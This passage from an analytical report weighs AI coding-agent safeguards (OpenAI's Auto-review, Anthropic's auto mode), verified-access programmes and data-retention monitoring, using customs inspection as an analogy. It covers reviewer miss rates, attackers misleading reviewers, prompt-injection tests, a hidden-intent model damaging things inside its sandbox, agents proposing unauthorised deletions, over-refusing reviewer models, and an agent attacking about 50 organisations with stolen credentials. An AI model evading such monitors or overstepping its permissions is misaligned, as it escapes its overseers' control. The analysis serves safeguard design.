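| Planted instructions aimed at running hostile code or stealing data | 99.3% |
| Hard monitoring benchmark, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it | 96.1% |

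The 99.3% figure covers only selected kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to the reviewer rating the missed cases as too minor to block. On real traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that the reviewer adds little friction, but users may not have read what they approved, so it is poor evidence that the reviewer judges requests well.

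Trębacz and colleagues describe further limits. Human and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, so OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee of security. The reviewer examines only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so a model that was hiding its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox without review. Such a model could also make a harmful request look innocent.

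### How far to trust the companies' figures

Both companies sell the replacement, and they also gain when agents run for hours without stopping, because customers use more of the product. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic's results but wanted more independent confirmation.

Anthropic commissioned some outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to that result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest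 models with the checks bypassed. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. So even in a test that a competitor paid for, the reviewer prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

A more specific objection is that the 1,053 testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompts, and knows which commands are unusual for her project. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.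 But users had chosen their own mode, and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session in each, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

Even so, the gap in the controlled study is too wide for artificial conditions to explain easily. If working developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would stop 54% of clearly dangerous commands, still far fewer than the classifier. The objection about testers doesn't apply to the records of standing permissions and bypassed sessions, which come from ordinary use. Together these figures show that routine prompts protect users much less than they appear to, and that an automatic reviewer can do better against obvious danger. A classifier may still be no better than someone who reads every prompt, and Anthropic itself wrote that for a careful reviewer auto mode was "arguably a regression".

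### When nobody has said what is allowed

Obviously dangerous commands are the easier case. An agent can also do harm with an ordinary command aimed at the wrong thing, such as a colleague's files. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests of this kind, which asked the agent to delete old branches of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request involved a mix of things the user could change and similar things she could not.

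Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project folder. The classifier does not check such edits because users can review them with version-control software, which records each change. That reasoning is weaker when the file controls a running system. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that neither miss rate is comparable with the 17% Anthropic reported for real overstepping, because they designed their requests to be ambiguous.

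*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up, explains most of the misses. It tested the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a rival agent. The automatic reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions respectively. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't say that it should delete only her own files.

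The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of mistake fell, as refinement requires. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Some of the samples are small (Claude Code had only 24 unauthorised actions), and the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would leave things out and probably gain less.

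Replacing the reviewer with a more capable model helped much less. Misses stayed about the same for Qwen Code and rose slightly for Codex, from 77 of 84 to 82. For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but this was because the stronger model refused to answer in all 197 cases that reached the classifier's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

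Clear instructions do not help if the reviewer can disregard them. In one run, Codex's reviewer correctly rated 76 unauthorised actions as having little authorisation. It blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the action seemed small or reversible. Designers have to decide whether a lack of permission alone is enough to block an action.

These tests also show that the number of refusals is a poor guide to how many dangerous actions a reviewer misses. Suppose that all seven refusals in OpenAI's example were correct. The user would see the same three prompts whatever share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches. If it catches 90%, it probably missed one at most, but if it catches only 7%, as Codex's reviewer did on the ambiguous requests, it missed about 93.

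Neither team measured how well people would judge the same requests. A programmer knows which jobs are hers, but a classifier has that information only if she or the system supplies it. Her attention is therefore probably more useful at the start of a task, when she can set limits or correct a plan, than at the four-hundredth command.

### A stricter review prompt that lasted four days

Auto-review follows written instructions, so OpenAI can change what it blocks by rewriting them. Version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program, which Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) dates to 9 July 2026, included new instructions. OpenAI removed them in version 0.144.2 on 13 July. In the release note, quoted in Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, OpenAI wrote that it had restored the earlier review policy "after rolling back a prompting regression". A regression is a change that makes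 software work worse.

OpenAI confirmed the reversal in its note but did not explain what had gone wrong. Vaughan, who writes about Codex, reports that the new instructions were meant to catch more dangerous operations. He says the reviewer instead treated ordinary uploads of code to a company's own private store as data theft, and blocked routine software package releases and scheduled password and key changes. These details come only from Vaughan, but they would explain why the reversal came so quickly. Programmers upload code many times a day, and a user whose upload fails can give Codex full access by changing one setting.

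The reversal probably wasn't real erosion, since OpenAI returned to a policy it had already tested and used. But if the new instructions caught some attacks that the old ones missed, users lost that protection, and OpenAI published no figures for either version. Vaughan rightly concludes that no set of tests can guarantee that a rewritten prompt is better than the old one, but a modest test would have caught this fault. OpenAI already had a sample of real requests that users had approved, and running the new instructions on it before release should have revealed a sudden rise in blocked uploads.

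### Why OpenAI prefers few false alarms

OpenAI had argued months earlier that an annoying check will not last. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its researchers describe an AI reviewer that comments on programmers' proposed changes. They write that defences often fail because they are so impractical that people choose not to use them. They therefore let the reviewer miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, and judge each possible comment by this sum:

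value of a comment = chance it is correct × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten through distraction and lost trust. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If a reviewer reported every suspicion, many of its comments would, on average, waste more time than they saved, and programmers would learn to skip them all, including the correct ones.

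Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of this reviewer's comments, which suggests they take it seriously. The figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. When OpenAI trains models to write code, its automatic checks instead aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no programmer has to read the false alarms.

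By the same calculation, if a fault would take up 100 hours of work, a comment is worth making even when the chance of the fault is only about one in 400. OpenAI's preference for few false alarms therefore suits ordinary bugs, which later testing may catch, better than it suits an agent about to delete a live database. A designer can set a different threshold for each kind of action and keep the strictest for damage that nobody can undo.

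Anthropic's auto mode does something like this. Its classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outsider, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People may well read more carefully when they see three prompts in 10,000 actions instead of 720, but neither company's account includes data on how often they catch a dangerous command in the remaining prompts.

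## Giving verified users lighter checks

A classifier sorts requests mostly by their content, but a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words. A company can treat them differently only if it knows who is asking and why. Customs agencies have the same problem with containers that look alike, so many of them vet a firm in advance and then inspect its shipments less often.

### How a firm becomes a trusted trader

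The United States started the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. It is voluntary, and it is open to importers, carriers, customs brokers and other firms that handle cargo. GAO described the process in 2017:

1. The firm compares its own security with the minimum criteria for its type of business, and signs an agreement with customs.
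2. A customs specialist looks into the firm's history of obeying customs law.
3. The specialist searches the firm's security plan for gaps and accepts or rejects the firm within 90 days. An accepted firm starts to receive benefits.
4. Within about a year, the specialist visits the firm to confirm that the security measures exist. For importers, the specialist also visits at least one foreign supplier.
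5. The firm updates its self-assessment every year, and customs repeats the full check at least every four years.

The criteria cover, for example, how a firm controls the seals on its containers and screens new employees. In return, customs lowers the risk score of the firm's shipments, which should lead to fewer examinations. The score falls further after the visit, and again if the firm's security exceeds the minimum. Approved trucking firms can use special lanes at many land crossings. When customs picks a member's shipment for examination, it tries to move the shipment ahead of non-members' shipments in the queue. Other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, still choose which shipments they inspect.

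Many other countries run similar schemes under the name Authorised Economic Operator, a model that the World Customs Organization promotes. An applicant typically needs a clean customs record, reliable accounts, sound finances and secure premises. Some countries accept each other's vetting, and by late 2016 the United States had such arrangements with 11 partners, including the European Union.

### Whether members received fewer examinations

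In 2014 US customs advertised that top-tier members were nine times less likely than non-members to face a security examination, and that second-tier members were about 3.5 times less likely. But when GAO checked the agency's data for 2011 to 2015, it found that members did not consistently have fewer examinations, fewer holds or shorter processing times than non-members. Firms that had passed a visit did not consistently do better than firms still waiting for one.

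These results surprised the programme's director, whose staff then found apparent errors in the data or the formulas. GAO therefore concluded that customs could not tell whether members were getting the advertised benefits. Customs had used the faulty system since 2012 without regularly reviewing its data.

Customs took two years to repair its records. It found some members with the wrong status in its system and had corrected their accounts by March 2019, when GAO closed its recommendation. GAO based that decision on the corrected records, not on evidence that members' shipments were examined less often. Even with good data, comparing members with non-members could mislead, since members may ship different goods by different routes. Comparing the same firms before and after they joined would be more informative.

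In 2015 the Congressional Research Service recorded complaints from some trusted traders that the benefits did not justify the effort and expense of certification. Most of the trade officials GAO interviewed spoke well of the programme, so opinion was divided. If a firm cares only about inspections, it should join when

shipments a year × fall in inspection rate × cost of an inspection > yearly cost of membership

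Suppose membership costs $20,000 a year, each inspection costs the firm $500, and joining lowers the share of its shipments inspected from 10% to 2%. The firm then needs more than 500 shipments a year to benefit. If customs inspects only 5% of non-members' shipments and still 2% of members', the firm needs more than 1,333. These figures are invented, but they show why such schemes appeal mainly to large traders, and less in countries that inspect few shipments.

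Albania had 16 Authorised Economic Operators at the end of 2024, including five that joined that year, according to the Albanian Customs Administration's *The Green Book 2024*, while CTPAT in the United States has almost 11,000 members. Albania has a much smaller economy. It had also cut inspections to 12% of import shipments by 2012, so its traders already had much of the benefit of membership without applying. A scheme with so few members can do little to reduce the total burden on honest traders.

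### What happened when members broke the rules

In January 2026 GAO reported that 480 CTPAT members, about 4%, had been involved in security incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Almost half of these roughly 2,200 incidents concerned drugs. Members' incidents made up only 1% of all cargo incidents, although members carry over half of US imports by value. This comparison makes members look better than it should, because 81% of all incidents involved express parcel carriers, whose business is very different. The count also leaves out incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices found.

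Official guidance required staff to investigate every incident involving a member. They completed 35 investigations in five years, covering under 2% of the incidents. Officials told GAO that the guidance was out of date and that they decided case by case. Customs recorded suspending or removing 166 of the 480 members, but GAO found about 30 apparent duplicates in the records, so the real number may be lower.

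Customs could be slow to react, as one air carrier's case shows. In September 2021 officers seized prescription medicine from its cargo. Staff noted they would not investigate and gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before customs suspended it in October 2023. Customs readmitted it in April 2024, and it had another incident that day. By the end of September it had been involved in 76 incidents, and GAO found no record of further action. An airline carries other companies' goods, so it may not have been at fault each time, but customs could not know without investigating.

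GAO blamed the lack of clear, written criteria for suspending members. Officials said they preferred to help members fix their security before punishing them, which is reasonable after a first incident. But an agency that works with a firm for years may start to treat each incident as an exception. Before admitting anyone, a designer should decide which events will lead to an investigation or a suspension, and what a suspended user must do to return.

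### Earning lighter checks with a clean record

Australia's agriculture department uses a more automatic method, the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme, for some plant products. Officers inspect every consignment at first. Once an importer has passed a set number of inspections in a row, officers inspect only a fraction of its consignments. If one fails, the importer returns to full inspection until it has another run of consecutive passes.

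Suppose the importer must pass n inspections in a row, officers then inspect a fraction f, and each consignment has a probability p of breaking the rules. If officers notice every violation they inspect, then in the long run

average share inspected = f ÷ [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁿ]

An importer might qualify for a lighter inspection rate of 25% after 10 passes in a row. A careful importer, with violations in 1% of its consignments, sends about 11 under full inspection before it qualifies. It then sends about 400 more before officers find a violation, because 1 in 100 has one and officers open 1 in 4. In total, officers inspect about 111 of the 411 consignments, or 27%. If a careless importer has violations in 20% of its consignments, officers inspect 76% of them, and they never have to judge which importer is careful to apply the right rate.

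A careful importer faces about eight extra inspections on average after each failure. The penalty is automatic, so a friendly official cannot overlook it as easily as US customs staff overlooked the air carrier. Careful importers would qualify whatever the penalty was, so their qualifying doesn't show that the penalty makes importers more careful. To find out whether it does, officials would have to compare importers under the rule with similar importers outside it.

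A newcomer can earn lighter checks this way without paying for certification, although an importer with two consignments a year would need five years to complete 10 passes. An AI company could similarly narrow the safety margin for accounts with a long clean history. But an importer has to ship real goods to build a record, while an attacker can send thousands of harmless requests at little cost. The method therefore works better against minor misuse than against weapons research, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

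### Who gets the inspections that trusted firms avoid

Suppose a customs agency handles 100,000 shipments a year and inspects 10,000. It gives trusted status to firms that send 70,000 of the shipments and inspects 2% of those shipments, which takes 1,400 inspections. It could use the other 8,600 inspections on the remaining 30,000 shipments, raising their inspection rate from 10% to about 29%. Or it could keep their rate at 10% and do only 4,400 inspections in total.

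The last two columns below show how many violations officers would find if they caught every violation in the shipments they inspected. In the first of these, 0.1% of trusted shipments and 1% of others break the rules. In the second, the rate is 0.5% for both groups.

| Policy | Trusted firms' rate | Others' rate | Total inspections | Found, trusted firms safer | Found, no difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
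| No trusted status | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 37 | 50 |
| Keep the total | 2% | 29% | 10,000 | 87 | 50 |
| Keep others' rate | 2% | 10% | 4,400 | 31 | 22 |

If trusted firms are safer, the agency can either move inspections from them to other traders and catch more than twice as many violations, or cut its total inspections by 56% and catch only about 15% fewer. If trusted firms are no safer, moving the inspections catches no more violations and nearly triples the burden on other honest traders. The scheme's benefit therefore depends on how well the vetting identifies safer firms. The agency can test this with the 1,400 inspections it still makes of trusted shipments, if it chooses them at random. If officers found no violations in those, the agency could be 95% confident that the true violation rate among trusted shipments was below about 0.2%.

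Exempting some users can justify a stricter threshold for everyone else, although it does not automatically mean more checks for them, because an AI classifier already checks every request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help writing an exploit, and 10 of them are criminals. If 900 of the honest ones move to a verified programme, the criminals' share of those left rises from 1% to 10%. Blocking that kind of request for unverified users then becomes easier to defend, which leaves the 90 honest people who remain worse off.

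### How AI companies verify users

By 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers. Anthropic said its staff vetted these users by hand, checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and kept its information secure. In April 2026 the company released its first Mythos model only to selected security organisations and infrastructure providers, under the name Project Glasswing. It later extended access to 150 more organisations, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. In June, Anthropic let everyone who had that model upgrade to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

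In April, Anthropic also opened a programme that security professionals could apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the version in place since October, which has three tiers and covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of what it allows | Users per organisation | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
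| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems, as tests | 25 | None set |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those applying for Red Team Access must also prove they do red-team work, for example with professional certificates. They must use company-controlled devices and check their employees' backgrounds. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless it gets separate permission to serve customers. Every tier still forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

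Biologists waited longer. In June Anthropic promised some of them access within weeks, because Fable 5 blocked most of their work. By August it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals the same model families with safeguards it describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". Cyber verification does not loosen the biology safeguards.

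AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements. The terms for biology Trusted Access limit customers to the research described in their approved application, which can include vaccine development and public-health work. This makes misuse easier to recognise, but a scientist who follows up an unexpected result may go outside the terms.

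### What verification can achieve

Verification helps the users whom classifiers wrongly stop most often. In the earlier example of a million users, 50,000 specialists accounted for 18,000 of the 20,000 wrongful stops each week. If the company verifies 30,000 of those specialists and their weekly stop rate falls from 36% to 4%, it prevents 9,600 wrongful stops a week. This cuts the total by almost half while changing the checks for only 3% of users.

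Loosening the threshold for everyone would have helped attackers too. Verification adds information that the text of a request does not contain. It can therefore reduce false positives without letting more harm through, as long as few dangerous people get verified and few verified accounts end up with people who would misuse them.

Approval can also be quick. A researcher writing in AppSec Santa hit one of Claude's blocks in the morning and was approved that afternoon. A two-day wait is tolerable for someone who will use the system for years. But in July Anthropic warned that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still be blocked on legitimate work. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic's target waits do not show how long applicants actually wait, so an assessor should ask for that figure and the share of applications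 approved.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because it has fewer restrictions. If a company verifies 10,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, it should expect about 10 stolen accounts a year. A drug smuggler has a similar reason to hide a package in a trusted trader's truck, perhaps without the trader's knowledge.

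Anthropic has tried to make stolen credentials less useful. Defense Access requires organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment therefore works for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier and will require a login method that resists phishing. In 2025 it was also paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

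These measures do little against an insider, such as an employee who misuses a genuine account. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce the risk, but an employee may become disgruntled or accept a bribe years after passing a check. This is a good reason to keep recording what verified users do, even while blocking less of it. Anthropic requires data retention in the programme by default. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, but those with an exemption can now join for internal work.

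Anthropic relies partly on organisations to attest that they have the required controls, while US customs sends someone to check. But Anthropic's software can check some of these controls, and part of an account stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users in the two higher tiers on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. Like the Australian rule, this takes effect without an official deciding to act. For other violations, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It can therefore act much faster than customs did, but a testing firm whose business depends on the model cannot predict what would make it lose access.

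### Who is left out

A freelance penetration tester cannot get Red Team Access because only organisations can apply. A small testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, other proof such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability, or at least a year of business registration and two certified testers. These rules make it harder for a criminal to set up a company and apply, but they also exclude some honest beginners.

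Eligibility for verification can also depend on how a user gets access to the model. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user doing defensive work asked how to apply and learned that only enterprise teams could, not people on individual plans. OpenAI's preference for institutions with service agreements probably excludes many small laboratories in the same way.

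Foreign users can join Anthropic's cyber programme, which accepts passports and some British accreditations. But Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. The operator of a foreign power grid may not want to tell that government which of its systems it is testing, and cannot be sure its application will be viewed favourably. The remaining restrictions may therefore weigh heavily on defenders outside the United States, while the attackers they face may be using models with no such restrictions.

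### When influential users stop complaining

Verification also changes who objects to the control. Large security firms and research institutes have the most to lose from wrongful blocks and the means to organise against them. They are also the most likely to qualify for lighter checks. Once they qualify, the company faces less pressure to weaken the control for everyone. Some verified organisations may come to prefer strict rules for others, since their access gives them an advantage over competitors.

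When verified users move to lighter checks, the people still subject to the public classifier have less influence. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation may stop improving when the customers who care most about quality leave, because it loses their complaints. Verified users remain customers, but they have less reason to complain about a classifier that no longer checks their requests. A mistake that would have annoyed a thousand professionals may now annoy only students and freelancers, who are less likely to know whom to contact or to be listened to.

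The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether verifying some users makes a company less likely to improve its controls for everyone else. Anthropic opened cyber verification in April and still reduced wrongful blocks on ordinary defensive coding in September, so verification did not stop it from improving the public classifier. In biology, however, it said in August that it would meet professional researchers' needs through trusted access, and it kept blocking their work on the public model. That may be the right decision for dangerous research, but it gives the company less reason to find out which of those blocks are unnecessary.

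Verification probably protects a control from its strongest opponents, but the checks that remain for other users may become less accurate. A company can reduce that risk by silently running the public classifier on verified users' requests, where their agreements allow it, and counting how many it would have blocked. Most of those requests are legitimate, so the count would give a regular estimate of false positives in specialist work, even if no unverified user complained. Verified professionals ask different questions from students, so the company would also need to review a sample of blocked requests from ordinary accounts.

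## Keeping monitoring in place when customers can leave

Importers can sometimes switch to a different port or route, as Philippine importers did, but their goods still have to clear the same country's customs. A bank that dislikes an AI company's rules can buy a similar model from another company. A customs agency with burdensome checks therefore mainly risks a political fight, while an AI company also risks losing the customers it is checking.

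If a customer cares only about money, she leaves when

yearly burden of the control > yearly advantage over the best alternative + cost of switching

As an invented example, suppose a model is worth $2 million a year more to a bank than the next best one, and switching would cost $500,000. Over one year, the bank will tolerate a control that costs it up to $2.5 million. If a rival then improves its model and the advantage falls to $200,000, the bank will tolerate a cost of only $700,000. Customers may therefore accept a control while the model's developer has a large lead and reject the same control a few months later, when the lead has shrunk.

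### Why Anthropic wanted to store traffic

The clearest case is the 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Organisations with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models, but had to turn storage on wherever they used the new ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already stored.

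Anthropic hoped to find patterns in the stored requests, such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt to see if one works. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters another example, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

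Storing past requests lets a monitoring system combine weak evidence about an account. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, who sends one slightly suspicious request a day, and that an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to send each of these requests. After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is only about 0.003%. If the requests are independent evidence, twelve of them multiply the odds by 3¹², or about 531,000, and the chance rises to 84%. A system that can look back only seven days multiplies the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, and the chance rises to only about 2%. Real requests are not independent, since a penetration tester may ask all twelve questions for one honest job, so 84% is too high. But how long the system keeps records clearly matters, as well as whether it keeps them.

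Storage can also protect the customer. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) pointed out that Anthropic wanted to catch people who use a stolen account or key to attack the company that owns it. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking at multiple requests together.

Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) described misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarised one of these operations, in which an AI agent delegated attacks on roughly 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This is good evidence that attacks extend over many requests, but it only weakly supports the new rule because the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule did not cover.

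### Why customers objected

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Many regulated companies still could not easily accept the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the obstacles they reported. A business that adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Separate rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and reports on the safety of drugs. A law firm that let Anthropic's reviewers read a client's file might breach its duty to that client even if the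 reviewers were careful, and a discount would not remove that risk.

Some organisations avoided Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to expose its private questions.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", in a passage that Axios quoted. The company nevertheless called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

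Its main competitor did not follow. On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and the model's answers on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
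2. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, and can decide whether to act against the account. Its staff do not see the conversation.
4. The customer investigates using its own records, and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI also noted, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed that outsiders could not yet check OpenAI's claim that it could trace patterns without anyone at the company reading the content. OpenAI has since produced a technical paper.

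### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or outputs. The customer's security team then looks up the conversations and, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), reports back to Anthropic.

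| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks across requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds the records | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys |
| Who reads flagged conversations | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
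| How the provider learns what happened | Reads the conversation | The customer reports back | Sees category and severity, then asks the customer |

The automated monitoring stayed in place, and it is probably the most valuable part, since nobody could read all this traffic by hand. The customer now keeps the records and does the human review. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so Anthropic has less direct access to the evidence than it had in June.

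The retention period may also have changed. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer could keep records for seven days instead of 30, monitoring would nominally remain in place but miss slower attacks. An assessor should therefore ask how short a retention period Anthropic accepts.

From 1 September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the replacement was ready. Its public beta opened 83 days later, on 23 November. The original retention rule had been in force for only 84 days, and the export controls had kept the models offline for 18 of them. During the 83-day gap, safeguards could screen these customers' requests only one at a time, the weakness Anthropic had introduced the rule to fix.

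Anthropic met its target of starting the rollout in the autumn, but the beta is limited to eligible customers and does not yet cover everyone who received the waiver. Pogorelec reported on 25 November that it was available on Anthropic's own platform and those of Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come.

### Erosion or redesign

The waiver was an erosion of the rule, because Anthropic offered no evidence that the risk had fallen. In the same announcement, it said it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the previous few months. The waiver covered only some customers, many of them large, known companies that were probably less likely than average to attack anyone. But criminals steal large companies' credentials, which Anthropic had given as a reason for the rule.

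The permanent system is better described as a redesign. The customers' objections were reasonable, because the confidentiality rules they cited protect patients, bank clients and people in legal trouble, and storing those people's information with another company creates its own risk. If the new system detects as much misuse as the old one while fewer outsiders hold the data, it reduces the burden without making anyone less safe. Neither company has published detection rates that would show whether it detects as much.

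Losing independent review is a real drawback, and how serious it is depends on who is misusing the model. When a thief uses a bank's key, the bank is the victim, so its staff want to stop the thief, and they know better than Anthropic what normal work looks like. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the customer still wants to know, but may fear a lawsuit and be slow to report what happened. If the wrongdoer is the customer's own management, the security team works for the people it should be investigating. US customs officials worried about a similar conflict when terminal operators offered to scan their own customers' containers.

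Customer review also makes it harder to improve the monitoring. Anthropic has said that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, and its own reviewers could have learned from both. Now the company depends on what customers report, and it does not use the stored conversations to train its classifiers. A security team that dismisses a hundred mistaken cases may not explain each one. Anthropic could ask customers for a short verdict in a fixed format on every case, without any conversation content, and publish the share they judged mistaken.

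OpenAI has kept a stronger reserve power. Under its developer documentation, it can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. As with risk-based inspection, a few customers lose privacy for a stated reason while most keep it. The notice gives a dishonest customer time to leave, but it would not necessarily warn a dishonest employee working for a customer.

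The documentation also shows that OpenAI keeps ordinary API customers' logs for up to 30 days by default and grants zero retention only on approval. The two companies were therefore competing over the terms of an exemption for large customers, and most users were not involved.

Competition probably explains the waiver better than it explains the redesign. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-security group that includes the largest US banks had spent months working on the design with Anthropic, so that work must have begun well before OpenAI's preview. But Anthropic could have kept the rule in place until the replacement was ready. Instead, it waived the rule 13 days after OpenAI offered the same customers a way to avoid storage, starting with the customers who had the most trouble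 with the rule and could most easily leave. This is close to what the claim about friction predicts.

But competition did not eliminate monitoring. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for zero-retention customers checked each interaction separately, so Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI more monitoring than it had before. Anthropic reached much the same design by relaxing a stricter rule. The two companies may have been able to do this only because a technical compromise existed. No similar compromise is available when a customer wants the forbidden answer itself.

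### Do customers leave over price or over safeguards?

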